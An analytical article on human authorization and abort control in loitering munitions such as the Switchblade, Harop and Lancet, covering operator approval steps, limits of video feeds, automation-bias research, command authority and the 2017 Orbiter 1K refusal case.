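# Human authorization and abort control in loitering munitions

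## What loitering munitions are and where people control them

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead that can wait over an area before it attacks a target by flying into it, destroying itself in the process. Newspapers often call these weapons "kamikaze" or "suicide" drones. The first ones appeared in the 1980s for use against air-defence radars, which are hard to hit because their crews move them and switch them off. An aircraft that can circle for hours is useful when the attacker knows a radar is in the area but not exactly where. Since the early 2010s manufacturers have turned to smaller models for infantry to use against vehicles and people. The number of states with companies making loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022, according to an estimate cited in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study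 of how these weapons affect human control over the use of force.

Loitering munitions raise the question of human control because they wait before striking. Whoever launches one may not yet know what it will hit, or when. The target can be chosen an hour or more after launch, either by an operator, who watches the weapon's sensor feed and can send it commands, or by software on board.

### Missiles and other drones

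A guided missile can also steer itself onto a target, even a moving one. But a homing missile has little time or space to search, so the person who fires it normally has a particular target in mind. A loitering munition can stay in the air for about ten minutes to nine hours, depending on the model, and in many cases its operator can call off an attack. Some models can land and be reused if they find nothing to attack. The distinction between the two is partly a matter of labels. The United States officially classes the Switchblade, its best-known loitering munition, as a missile, and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a leading maker, describes its own products as a combination of missile and drone.

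A loitering munition is itself the projectile, whereas a reusable armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fires missiles and flies home. Loitering munitions are also usually far cheaper. Bode and Watts think a Switchblade 300, which fits in a backpack, probably costs $50,000, compared with $32 million for some versions of the Reaper and about $140,000 for one of its Hellfire missiles. An army can afford to give a weapon this cheap to an infantry platoon, so the person deciding whether to strike may be close to the fighting and in danger.

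First-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which both armies in Ukraine use in great numbers, are harder to distinguish from loitering munitions. An FPV drone is typically a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it by hand using video from its camera, usually toward a target that someone else has already found. The operator of a typical loitering munition does much less flying. Steve Gitlin, then marketing chief of the Switchblade's maker AeroVironment, said in 2020 that the operator indicates what the camera should look at and the onboard computer flies the aircraft there. The difference is one of degree, because operators can fly many loitering munitions by hand, and an FPV pilot can wait near a road for a few minutes if the battery allows.

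Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* explains that loitering munitions are a subset of one-way attack drones. The basic version of the Iranian Shahed-136 falls outside that subset because it flies to fixed coordinates, which its crew load before launch. It navigates by satellite and by measuring its own motion, with no operator guiding it. Bode and Watts left it out of their survey because they doubted that it counted as a loitering munition and had too little data on it. The distinction is blurry, because some later versions of the Shahed-136 have cameras and onboard guidance, and operators can give many loitering munitions a set of coordinates and use them like small cruise missiles.

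The basic Shahed shows that people can control the choice of target without controlling the attack. Someone picks the exact spot it will hit, unlike with a weapon that searches for its own target. But nobody is watching that spot when the drone arrives.

### Parts and phases of flight

Bode and Watts identify five main components that the systems in their survey generally share: a launcher, satellite navigation, sensors, a warhead and a ground control station. They treat the data link as part of the control station. This link carries video to the operator and commands to the weapon, and without it a person on the ground cannot intervene once the weapon is in the air.

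The launcher may be a catapult rail on a truck or a tube from which compressed gas ejects a small aircraft with folded wings. Models with rotors take off without a launcher. Satellite navigation lets the weapon follow a set route, though an enemy can jam or imitate the signals. Most types carry a daylight camera and an infrared camera. Types that attack radars carry a seeker that detects radar transmissions, either alongside the cameras or in place of them. Fragmentation warheads are used against people and unarmoured vehicles, and armour-piercing charges are used against tanks. Many models accept more than one kind of warhead. The control station is often a rugged laptop or tablet that shows the video and the weapon's position, height and speed.

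A loitering munition's flight has four phases: launch, navigation, loitering and attack. According to IAI, its Harop launches from a canister on a truck or ship, flies itself to a holding area that its crew programmed beforehand, and circles there. To attack, the operator directs it toward the target area and selects a target in the video image. The Harop then tracks the target, dives and explodes on impact. Not every flight follows this sequence. An operator who breaks off the dive can attack again with the same weapon, and a munition that goes straight to known coordinates hardly loiters at all.

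### Four points of control

From IAI's account of the Harop, Bode and Watts draw four points at which a person can exercise control:

1. Setting the area. People decide where to launch the weapon and where it will wait.
2. Redirecting the flight. The operator can change the route on the way to the holding area or inside it, or move the weapon somewhere else.
3. Approving the target. The operator looks at the target through the camera and judges whether an attack is appropriate.
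4. Aborting. If the situation on the ground changes, the operator can break off the attack.

The four points of control are far from equal. Setting the area limits where the weapon can strike, but someone chooses that area before anyone has seen the target. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the less that person can foresee who or what will be there. Redirecting the weapon can narrow the area again. Only approval ties a human judgment to a particular object, and only an abort can correct that judgment if, say, a civilian then walks into view. Redirecting, approving and aborting all require a working data link, and the last two also require a picture good enough to judge by.

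The list omits an earlier decision about weapons that search for targets on their own. Before launch, people also set the weapon's target profile, which is the set of sensor readings it will treat as a target. Bode and Watts cover this elsewhere, using a scheme from two 2020 studies that divide human control into three dimensions. The technological dimension consists of limits in the weapon's design, including its target profile. The situational dimension concerns where and for how long the weapon operates, and the decision-making dimension concerns how people supervise it. Under this scheme, the original version of IAI's older Harpy, a radar-hunting weapon with no camera, is still under some human control, because its users choose the area and the radar frequencies, though not the particular radar it attacks.

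The four points also come from a manufacturer's description of its own product. The design lets a person intervene at these points, but that doesn't show that anyone did so in a given attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by the person's position relative to a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets that match its profile without direct human involvement.

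Writers disagree about where "in the loop" ends and "on the loop" begins. Bode and Watts print a five-step scale, based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, in which a person who approves a target that the machine has found is only *on* the loop. To be in the loop, the person must weigh up the particular target or choose from a list that the system offers. Yet their own summary uses "human-in-the-loop" for operators who authorize strikes on targets designated by the system, and manufacturers use the phrase in that looser way too. The looser usage is simpler because it depends only on whether the weapon must wait for a person's approval. But it groups an operator who searched for a tank and found it with one who tapped "approve" when software drew a box around something. Bode and Watts worry that the second operator may trust the machine's suggestion too readily when tired or under fire.

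A model's category can change with its mode. The Mini Harpy, which IAI unveiled in 2019, carries both a radar seeker and cameras. It can reportedly attack a transmitting radar by itself, with the operator out of the loop. If the target does not transmit, an operator has to use the camera and approve the strike, which puts the operator in the loop.

A broken link can also take the human out of the loop. A weapon counts as on the loop only while somebody can stop it, so if the link fails and the weapon keeps searching and attacking, it is out of the loop. If the link fails before a weapon has received the approval it needs, and its software enforces that rule, it cannot attack. The human stays in the loop, but the mission fails. If the link fails after approval, a person has chosen the target but can no longer abort the attack.

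### Five systems

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), the companion to their report, describes 24 loitering munitions. The table lists five of them. Its last column reports what manufacturers advertise, which may differ from how armies use the weapons.

| System | Maker | First shown | Sensor | Endurance | Intended target | Advertised form of control |
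|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | IAI, Israel | No date given; development began in the 1980s | Radar seeker | 9 hours | Radars and air defences | Out of the loop: "fully autonomous" |
| Harop | IAI, Israel | 2009 | Daylight and infrared cameras | 9 hours | Radars, air defences and other valuable targets | In the loop, with abort |
| Switchblade 300 | AeroVironment, United States | 2011, to US officials | Camera | 10 to 15 minutes | People and unprotected weapons | In the loop, with abort |
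| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment, United States | 2020 | Daylight and infrared cameras | 40 minutes | Armoured vehicles and soldiers | In the loop, with abort and renewed attack |
| Lancet-3 | ZALA Aero, Russia | 2019 | Camera | 40 minutes | Vehicles and other ground targets | Mixed: operator with live video, but also "autonomously locating and striking" |

Several of these entries are uncertain. For the Switchblade 300, Watts and Bode give an endurance of 10 minutes and Drone Wars about 15. Some analysts describe the Harop as homing in on radars without human help, while IAI presents it as a weapon that an operator guides by camera. The figures date from early 2023, and newer variants can differ. A modernized Lancet reportedly flies for 60 minutes instead of 40. The Lancet's last entry is the least certain. The head of Rostec, the state conglomerate that ZALA Aero belongs to, said in 2022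 that the Lancet could reconnoitre and attack autonomously, but it also sends back live video and an operator can fly it manually.

### The limits of the public record

The catalogue is the fullest public source on how people control these weapons. Watts and Bode worked from open material, including brochures, government press releases, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media posts. They turned first to manufacturers and defence ministries where they could. They chose systems to cover established manufacturers, newer ones and weapons that had seen combat, and added a few that never entered service. Eight of the 24 systems are Israeli, four are American, and the other twelve come from eight other states. This is a reasonable way to study a range of designs, but the sample is not random, so a count within it is weak evidence of how many of the world's loitering munitions work in a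 given way.

All 24 weapons appear to have some automated navigation. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and makers or analysts say that a majority have an abort function. For at least eight, makers or outside observers mention software that recognizes targets or objects. From this Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without further human help. That seems too broad for the evidence. Eight is a third of the sample, and adding the radar hunters, which need no such software, still brings the total to less than half. The figure of eight is also uncertain, because it leaves out the Lancet-3 even though ZALA Aero has made such claims for it.

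The word "autonomous" causes much of the confusion. Elbit Systems, an Israeli manufacturer, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and in the same sentence says that it strikes targets designated by the operator. Here the word seems to cover flying and target tracking, in which software follows an object that a person has marked. It need not imply target recognition, in which software classifies objects by itself and can propose or choose one to attack. A British parliamentary committee also heard in 2018 that arms makers may emphasize autonomy when selling weapons and downplay it before the United Nations.

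Even accurate brochures don't show how armies use the weapons. Watts and Bode neither used the weapons nor watched anyone test them, and they call their entries indicative. Outsiders can usually find out whether a Switchblade has an abort command, but they can seldom find out when a soldier has orders to use it, because rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when and against what they may use force, are mostly secret. An army may own a weapon with an autonomous mode and forbid troops to use that mode, or buy one advertised as having a human in the loop and allow its operators to approve whatever the software suggests.

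## How an operator approves a target

AeroVironment has publicly described most of the steps an operator takes to approve a target for a Switchblade, which is more than other makers have published about their own munitions. Apart from a few remarks by soldiers, these descriptions are sales material, but they agree well enough to give a reasonable picture of the sequence.

### The Switchblade sequence

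An approval often begins with a cue from another aircraft. In a press release, AeroVironment (2022) introduced software that sends a target's coordinates from one of its small reconnaissance drones, such as the Puma, to a Switchblade 300. A soldier taps the target on a laptop, and the software turns the coordinates into a flight plan and a launch sequence. Nobody has to type in a grid reference, which removes a common source of error, but the software would not correct a mistake about what the Puma's camera showed.

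AeroVironment's chief executive said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Up Close With…Wahid Nawabi, CEO, chairman and president, AeroVironment* that a crew can launch a Switchblade before it has a target and pick one while the weapon is in the air.

After launch, the munition flies itself to the coordinates. The operator compares live video from the Puma reconnaissance drone and the munition to check that both cameras show the same object. AeroVironment presents this comparison as the way to get positive identification, which in American military usage means reasonable certainty that an object is a legitimate target. But the comparison can only show that the munition's camera is on the same truck the Puma found, and someone still has to judge whose truck it is. Without a second drone, the operator depends on the munition's own camera. *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* (Ball,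 2020) reports that the larger Switchblade 600 can fly "multiple confirmatory orbits" over the area while the operator looks.

Next the operator marks the target and arms the weapon. AeroVironment advertises "tap-to-target" guidance on a touchscreen tablet for the current Switchblade 600. Gitlin told The War Zone in 2020 that the operator "has to actually arm it", and described this as the point where the human is in the loop. Ball also describes the arming sequence as required. Neither makes clear whether arming comes before or after marking. A separate arming step is useful because the operator also uses the screen to point the camera, and without it the same gesture could select something to look at or something to destroy.

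The operator can also choose the angle, side and time of the attack. The data sheet for a newer model, AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition*, lists several "commit angles" and a camera that pans from the nose to the left side. This should let an operator fly past a target and begin the attack without losing sight of the target.

Once the operator commits, the weapon steers itself. Brian Young, AeroVironment's vice president for loitering munitions, told Osborn (2025) that the operator identifies the target and the Switchblade then "uses the pixels on that target" to drive into it. Strictly speaking, the operator has approved a patch of the video image, which the tracking software follows if the object moves. The software does not need to identify the object, so the operator has to judge whether it is a tank or a school bus.

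The operator can keep correcting the choice of target after that. At Fort Hood, Texas, in September 2025, a soldier who had just finished a five-day course on the Switchblade 600 said that operators can "adjust right up until impact" (Ashley, 2025, *1st Cavalry Division conducts first Switchblade 600 live fire at Fort Hood*). These accounts all describe what the operator does with the controls, but not who has permission to do it. A commentary from the Modern War Institute notes that US Army doctrine gives little guidance on who may approve a strike that a drone has cued.

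### Harop, SkyStriker, Lancet and KUB

The Harop sequence ends much like the Switchblade's, with an operator selecting a target in the video, but the Harop can do more searching first. IAI advertises in its October 2025 brochure, *HAROP*, that the weapon can work "without prior intelligence" for nine hours, during which it seeks, locates and identifies targets in a designated area and plans an attack route.

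This wording doesn't make clear who identifies the target. In the sentence, the Harop finds and identifies targets, but the brochure also describes a "man-in-the-loop attack". Perhaps software finds candidates and an operator confirms one. Or perhaps an operator finds and identifies the target using the Harop's camera, and the copywriter used the weapon's name as shorthand for the whole system. The operator's job is quite different in the two cases, but both would fit the phrase "man in the loop".

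Elbit's statement that the operator designates the SkyStriker's targets is similarly ambiguous. The operator could mark a target in live video or give its location before launch. A Lancet operator can certainly select a target from live video, but it is uncertain whether the weapon can also select one without the operator.

The approval process for the KUB, another ZALA Aero munition, is the least like the Switchblade's. The crew reportedly gives the KUB its target as either coordinates or an image loaded beforehand. Either way, someone chooses the target before the munition reaches it, possibly without a live view of it. There is little public evidence on the KUB.

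### Points, objects and classes

"Approving a target" can therefore mean approving a point on the map, an object in view, or any object of a given class.

An operator who approves a point accepts that the weapon will strike whatever is there when it arrives. This is nearly as good as approving the object itself if the target is a bridge or a bunker, but a parked truck may drive off or someone may walk up to it first. Gitlin mentioned satellite coordinates as an option for the Switchblade "if something's not moving", which is a sensible limit.

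An operator can approve an object they see at that moment, and software tracks the object if it moves so that the approval still applies to it. Most people imagine this arrangement when they hear that a human is in the loop.

With class approval, a person approves an attack on any object that fits a target profile, and the weapon selects one without anyone authorizing that particular target. The original Harpy works this way with radars. A preloaded image, such as the KUB's, can specify either a single target or a class. A stored picture of a particular bridge identifies one object, but a stored picture of a tank might match every tank of that model on the battlefield.

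| System | A point on the map | An object in view | Any object of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 (original) | Yes, for targets that stay still | Yes | Not advertised |
| Switchblade 400 and 600 Block 2 | Unclear | Yes | Software detects and classifies objects; attack on its own choice is under development |
| Harop | Unclear; the crew does set the holding area by location | Yes | Unclear from IAI's wording |
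| SkyStriker | Possible under Elbit's wording | Probably | Unclear |
| Lancet-3 | Unclear | Yes | Suggested by the head of Rostec |
| KUB | Yes, reportedly | Only through a preloaded image, reportedly | Possible if the image fits many objects |

The middle column is the best documented. The uncertainty in the last column matters more, because a weapon that accepts a class of targets doesn't need an operator at the moment of attack.

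### What the video feed can show

An operator can judge a target only as well as the picture allows. According to AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20*, live video lets users confirm a target's identity before they attack. How true this is depends on distance, light and what "identity" means.

In *Switchblade 400*, AeroVironment claims that its new anti-tank model of that name offers reliable target recognition at 5.5 km with the daylight camera but only 1.4 km with the infrared one. So at night the weapon has to come about four times closer. Flying straight at its loitering speed, it would cover 1.4 km in about 45 seconds, compared with almost three minutes for 5.5 km. Makers of military cameras tend to use "recognition" to mean telling a tank from a truck. Telling one side's tank from the other's is harder, especially in a war like Ukraine's, where both armies use many of the same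 Soviet designs.

People are even harder to identify. *Person identification from aerial footage by a remote-controlled drone* tested whether viewers could recognize their own teammates in drone images. They named them correctly in 36% of trials and mistook them for somebody else in 27%. They also said they recognized 19% of the strangers. An infantry operator usually has an easier question to answer, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle, so these figures shouldn't be applied directly to that task. But they suggest that an operator who thinks he recognizes a particular commander from the air has good reason to doubt it.

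The camera's frame also limits what the operator can see. When the operator zooms in to see a vehicle clearly, the road on either side drops out of view, and so does anyone walking toward the vehicle. People also overlook things inside the frame. In *Benchmarking Human Performance for Visual Search of Aerial Images*, participants were more likely to miss small targets and more likely to find those near the centre. They marked more false targets when a picture contained few real ones, possibly because they expected more. An operator looking for a tank with a munition that has twenty minutes of battery may similarly mistake something else for one.

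Video also arrives late. The U.S. Air Force's *Inside look* describes a crew member on a larger drone who had to keep a weapon on target with a delay of one and a half seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 21 metres. A Switchblade's operator is much closer and uses a direct radio link, so the delay is probably shorter.

Even with more observers and a better camera, people can misinterpret what they see. A former sensor operator told Coffee or Die that several people had watched the video in every engagement he took part in. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. The people watching the video could see the man's car, but they misread his movements and did not know who was in the courtyard.

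### Automation bias

When information about a target is ambiguous, a suggestion from software can sway the operator's decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice.

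*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) is the closest study to a test on soldiers. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They answered, received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, they had enough visual information to check the advice themselves.

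In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed the advice to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and civilians did so 9.0% of the time. Both figures are lowered by including rounds in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age and practice scores. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates people's distrust of AI, because it seems to include those who kept a first answer that already agreed with the advice.

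Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets did better. Experience with AI could also explain it, because they surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people gained such experience in between. The experiment tested only errors of commission, and the cadets were not under fire.

A second pair of experiments points to a much bigger effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played drone operators. In each trial they saw eight grey aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own view, which was random and contradicted theirs half the time. They could change their answer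 before deciding whether to fire a missile.

When a robot disagreed with their identification of a target as enemy or civilian, study participants reversed it in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy when the robot disagreed fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. The robot had told them beforehand that it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could mean killing children. Participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since they were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

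The gap is too large to be explained by the two teams' different ways of calculating their percentages. A better explanation is that people in the easier aircraft rounds could check the advice against a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. In the laboratory, participants who deferred to the robot had started out less confident (49 on a 100-point scale) than those who kept their own answer (66). Holbrook and colleagues say plainly that their task does not resemble real military target identification, but it is still a fair model of one situation an operator can face, having to decide with no independent way to check the machine.

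Other research fits this reading. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts doing their own kind of work. Three other studies of experts did find the bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed annotations suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Rejecting a proposed target can also mean extra work for an operator, since the munition may have to make another circuit over enemy positions with less battery.

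Training and expertise probably help, and people do not automatically obey machines. But a trained operator with a poor infrared picture and two minutes left is in a situation more like that of Holbrook's participants than that of a cadet comparing wing shapes.

### When software proposes the target

This matters for the Switchblade because its maker is adding software that can make suggestions. In October 2025, AeroVironment's *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munitions* announced three new variants with onboard computer vision that detects, classifies, locates and tracks "people, vehicles, and maritime vessels".

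AeroVironment's descriptions of the operator's role don't quite agree. Its announcement says the Switchblade 400 offers "autonomous detection, classification, and elimination of threats", but also that the new models keep the wave-off feature and a shared tablet interface for the operator. The weapon's web page advertises "Aided Target Recognition", which sounds as if a person decides with the software's help. In the data sheet, AeroVironment (2025) calls it "Automatic Target Recognition". The difference in wording may mean nothing, but it matches the distinction between object approval and class approval.

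Young was more careful in the interview with Osborn. He said that at present a human identifies and selects the target, and the optics and control system do the rest. AeroVironment is working on processors with which the system could identify targets in an area where the user expects them and "do the endgame targeting for you". Taken literally, that would let a person approve an area and a class of object, and the weapon would then select the target. It could also mean that the software finds the target and waits for the operator to approve it with a tap. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Up Close*, Nawabi described a later stage in which several Switchblades would divide targets among themselves, sometimes without being able to communicate. Nawabi called this the "Holy Grail" and thought it was coming.

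If the operator has to approve a vehicle the software has detected, they can catch a false classification, such as a tractor labelled as a tank. More importantly, they can make judgments the software was not built to make, which would be needed even if its classifications were perfect. "Person" and "vehicle" are not military categories, so the operator has to decide whether a person is a soldier, whether the soldier is trying to surrender, whether a vehicle is an ambulance, and who else is standing near it.

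Approval is much less useful for catching what the software leaves out, because an operator can reject a bad box but may never look at parts of the picture without a box. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes readers of X-ray screening images who relied too much on software that highlighted suspicious areas. Readers missed 21% of cancers when the software presented its cues in a "confirm" mode and 32% in an "interactive" mode. A box around a truck could similarly draw an operator's eye away from the children beside it, though these experiments did not test military targeting.

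The order of events may matter too. In both the aircraft and the drone-strike experiments, people formed their own opinion before they received the machine's assessment. An operator who first sees an object with a label already on it can't do that. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only on request. Either would be easy to build into a tablet, but would slow the operator down, and saving time is the main reason to buy the software. AeroVironment advertises that target recognition on the Switchblade 400 helps by "accelerating the kill chain".

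An operator may still do better with the software than without it. In a virtual-reality drone task, *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) found that groups deciding by majority were right 92% to 99% of the time when the AI gave a correct cue. People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An operator can't know beforehand whether the software is right in a particular case.

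### Longer observation or nominal approval

Supporters argue that loitering munitions should lead to better decisions than artillery does. An artillery crew usually cannot see the location it fires at, and nobody can call the shell back. An observer may be watching the target, but nothing they see after the gun fires can change the decision. The operator of a loitering munition can watch for several minutes, check from another angle, and decide much closer to impact. Bode and Watts acknowledge this argument, which analysts at a drone research centre used to suggest that these weapons might let operators distinguish civilians from combatants better than mortars, rockets and small missiles do.

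This argument is good where the operator has the time, but flying to a distant target uses up endurance. AeroVironment gives the Switchblade 300 Block 20 a range of 30 km and an endurance of a little over 20 minutes. At its loitering speed of 101 km/h, the flight out takes about 18 minutes, which leaves two or three minutes to observe the target. The Switchblade 600 would have about eight minutes left at 60 km, and the Switchblade 400 would have almost none at its full range of 65 km. Flying faster shortens the trip but presumably drains the battery sooner. A reconnaissance drone that has already been watching the target can make up for much of the lost observation time. Otherwise, only a weapon like the Harop, which has an endurance of nine hours, offers long observation at long range.

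Bode and Watts reply that artillery is different because a gunner fires at a particular place. They argue that a munition that searches for a type of object involves "more generalized decision-making in targeting", with less certainty about where the strike will fall. They fear that human control could then become "more nominal than meaningful", with a person still pressing the button but lacking the time or information to have a real chance of saying no. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* makes the same point about fighter pilots who supervise drones, warning that in the rush of combat a pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on an AI-generated target list.

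Their reply is weak when an operator finds a vehicle by camera, watches it for five minutes in daylight and then marks it, because that operator knows more about the target than most people who have ever fired a weapon at something several kilometres away. It is much stronger when software has picked the object, the picture is infrared and the battery is nearly flat. The same Switchblade could be used in either situation on the same day, and both would fit its brochure's description of a human in the loop.

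## Who may approve a strike, and how many weapons one person can supervise

The operator of a loitering munition is usually the last of several people involved in deciding on a strike. Armies divide the decision because the operator has the best view of the target but may not know where other friendly units are, what intelligence officers have learned about the house next door, or how much risk to civilians the government will accept.

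### How armies divide the decision

Governments and senior commanders set the rules of engagement before an operation begins, and often make them stricter than the law requires. Commanders also assign engagement authority, the power to permit an attack, to a particular level of command, such as a company or a battalion. Someone then has to positively identify each target and estimate the collateral damage, the harm an attack would do to civilians and their property. The operator makes a final check before starting the attack.

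Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds a truck loaded with mortar shells near a farmhouse. The rules of engagement allow attacks on vehicles supplying enemy troops, and the drone's crew is reasonably certain that the truck is one. Someone on the commander's staff works out how far fragments from the warhead would fly and who is likely to be within that distance. If the farmhouse is outside it, a company commander may be able to approve the strike. If the farmhouse is inside it and a family may be at home, the decision may go to a more senior officer. Approval could take several minutes, so the operator looks again to make sure it is still the same truck and nobody has walked up to it. These levels of command are only illustrative, since they differ between armies and even between operations.

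A collateral damage estimate can't make up for a mistaken identification, because it predicts harm to people near the target on the assumption that the target itself is legitimate. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets. People made most of those mistakes. Loitering munitions could make this problem worse because their small warheads should tend to produce low estimates. If a low estimate lets a more junior commander approve the strike, fewer people may check the identification.

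*Manes Declaration* (Manes, 2010), a court filing, gives some idea of how the US military applied this system to larger drones. It includes briefing slides that the Defense Department had released during a lawsuit about targeted killing. The slides covered how the military selects targets, which places it must not strike and how it estimates collateral damage. In an accompanying letter, a department lawyer wrote that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones the same way as those fired by other aircraft.

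A planned air strike goes through a headquarters with intelligence staff and lawyers, while an infantry unit can often fire its own mortars with much less consultation. A loitering munition such as the Switchblade flies like an aircraft, but infantry carry it and fire it like a mortar, so it is unclear which approval process should apply. *Marine Corps Loitering Munitions*, from the newsletter thecxfile, lists whether the platoon or the battalion should control these weapons among the critical questions facing the US Marine Corps. In *Strike Platoon*, Parrott (2022) proposed giving the Marines' lower-level commanders loitering munitions to support their own manoeuvres. This would allow faster strikes, which matters because a target may be gone by the time a distant headquarters replies. The objection is that a platoon under fire is more likely than a distant headquarters to see a threat,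 and has fewer people to question that judgement.

American forces were still writing their guidance in 2025. Military Times' *The Marines now have an official drone fighting handbook* (2025) reports that a full chapter on tactics for one-way attack drones was among the parts still missing from the handbook. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* describes a manual on the tactical use of small drones, ATP 3-90.51, as forthcoming.

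Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum, *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), set the goal of giving every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Hegseth as delegating authority "to procure and operate drones" to the troops. Authority to operate a drone does not include authority to approve a strike. But if many of these drones are armed, a battalion commander who insists on approving every attack will become a bottleneck, and there will be strong pressure to delegate that decision too.

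The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not specify what rank of commander should approve a strike. As CNAS explains, the Pentagon's 2012 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a human in or on the loop. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets or groups of targets that "an authorized human operator" has already selected.

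An approval can also go out of date, especially if it covers an area instead of a single truck. CNAS gives the example of LOCAAS, an American munition designed to find mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. Tests were successful, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, particularly with a larger search area or a longer flight. A data link would have let an operator confirm the target, but it would have added cost and an enemy could have attacked it.

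### Who can stop an attack

In American close air support, a controller with the ground troops clears the pilot to release a weapon and can also call off the attack. A pilot who has doubts can hold fire. Requiring both to agree to a strike, and letting either stop it, is a sensible rule for loitering munitions too. A mistaken abort usually wastes a few minutes or one munition, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken strike. The main exception is when friendly troops are under attack and need the target destroyed at once.

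The operator of a loitering munition can generally abort a strike alone, because the command is on the operator's own control unit. Whether the operator may do so without permission depends on the military unit's orders. An army could require the operator to ask first, though in the last seconds of a dive there would be no time for an answer. A commander watching the same video can also order an abort, but the order has to reach the operator, who then has to react. This delay is a good reason to let operators abort on their own judgment.

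An abort raises the question of whether the original approval still holds. If the operator aborted because a pedestrian was walking past the truck, the commander may be willing to let the operator recommit against the same truck once the pedestrian has gone. Switching to a second truck further down the road should require a new decision, unless the commander had approved both trucks or any vehicle of that kind.

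### The Orbiter 1K case

Someone at the controls can also refuse to begin an attack. Two employees of the Israeli arms manufacturer Aeronautics reportedly did this in 2017, when the company was trying to sell its Orbiter 1K loitering munition to Azerbaijan. The Israeli newspaper *Maariv* reported that August that they had complained to Israel's defence ministry. According to a summary by the USC Institute of Armenian Studies (2017), they alleged that the company had punished them for refusing to use an armed Orbiter against Armenian forces in what amounted to a live test. The company had recently sacked one, and the other was apparently about to leave.

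RFE/RL (2018), citing Israeli press reports, adds that Azerbaijani officials were considering a purchase worth about $20 million when they asked the company's team to demonstrate the weapon on Armenian soldiers. After the two employees refused, two higher-ranking executives agreed to carry out the attack. The Orbiter did not hit its target directly, but an Armenian colonel confirmed that two soldiers had been lightly wounded.

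Aeronautics denied the allegation. It said that only the buyer had used the aircraft operationally and that the company never carries out demonstrations on live targets, according to Armenpress' *Charges pressed against Israeli company and its senior employees*, which relays a report by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*.

Israel's defence ministry suspended the company's licence to export the weapon to Azerbaijan in August 2017. In January 2019 it also suspended the export licences of three senior company officials (Gross, *Licenses suspended for dronemaker accused of bombing Armenia for Azerbaijan*). A month later it let the company resume sales to Azerbaijan while the investigation continued (Gross, *Israeli dronemaker allowed to renew sales to Azeris, but top officials suspended*).

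Prosecutors charged Aeronautics and three senior officials with violating export laws in December 2021, according to the Jerusalem Post's *A-G indicts Aeronautics drone-maker, case details under gag order*. Globes' *Attorney General indicts Aeronautics* (2021) reports that the two sides had already agreed in principle on a plea bargain with a fine and community service, but the company objected to some of the terms. The attorney general had worried that a trial would damage Israel's diplomatic relations, because the company planned to call foreign witnesses to show that prosecutors had singled it out. English-language coverage does not appear to record a verdict.

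The evidence for an attack is fairly good, since the Armenian side confirmed the injuries. The evidence for the refusal is a complaint by two people who were in dispute with their employer. Their account is plausible, and the authorities investigated the complaint. The indictment doesn't confirm it, because a court order keeps the details secret and a violation of export law could take many forms.

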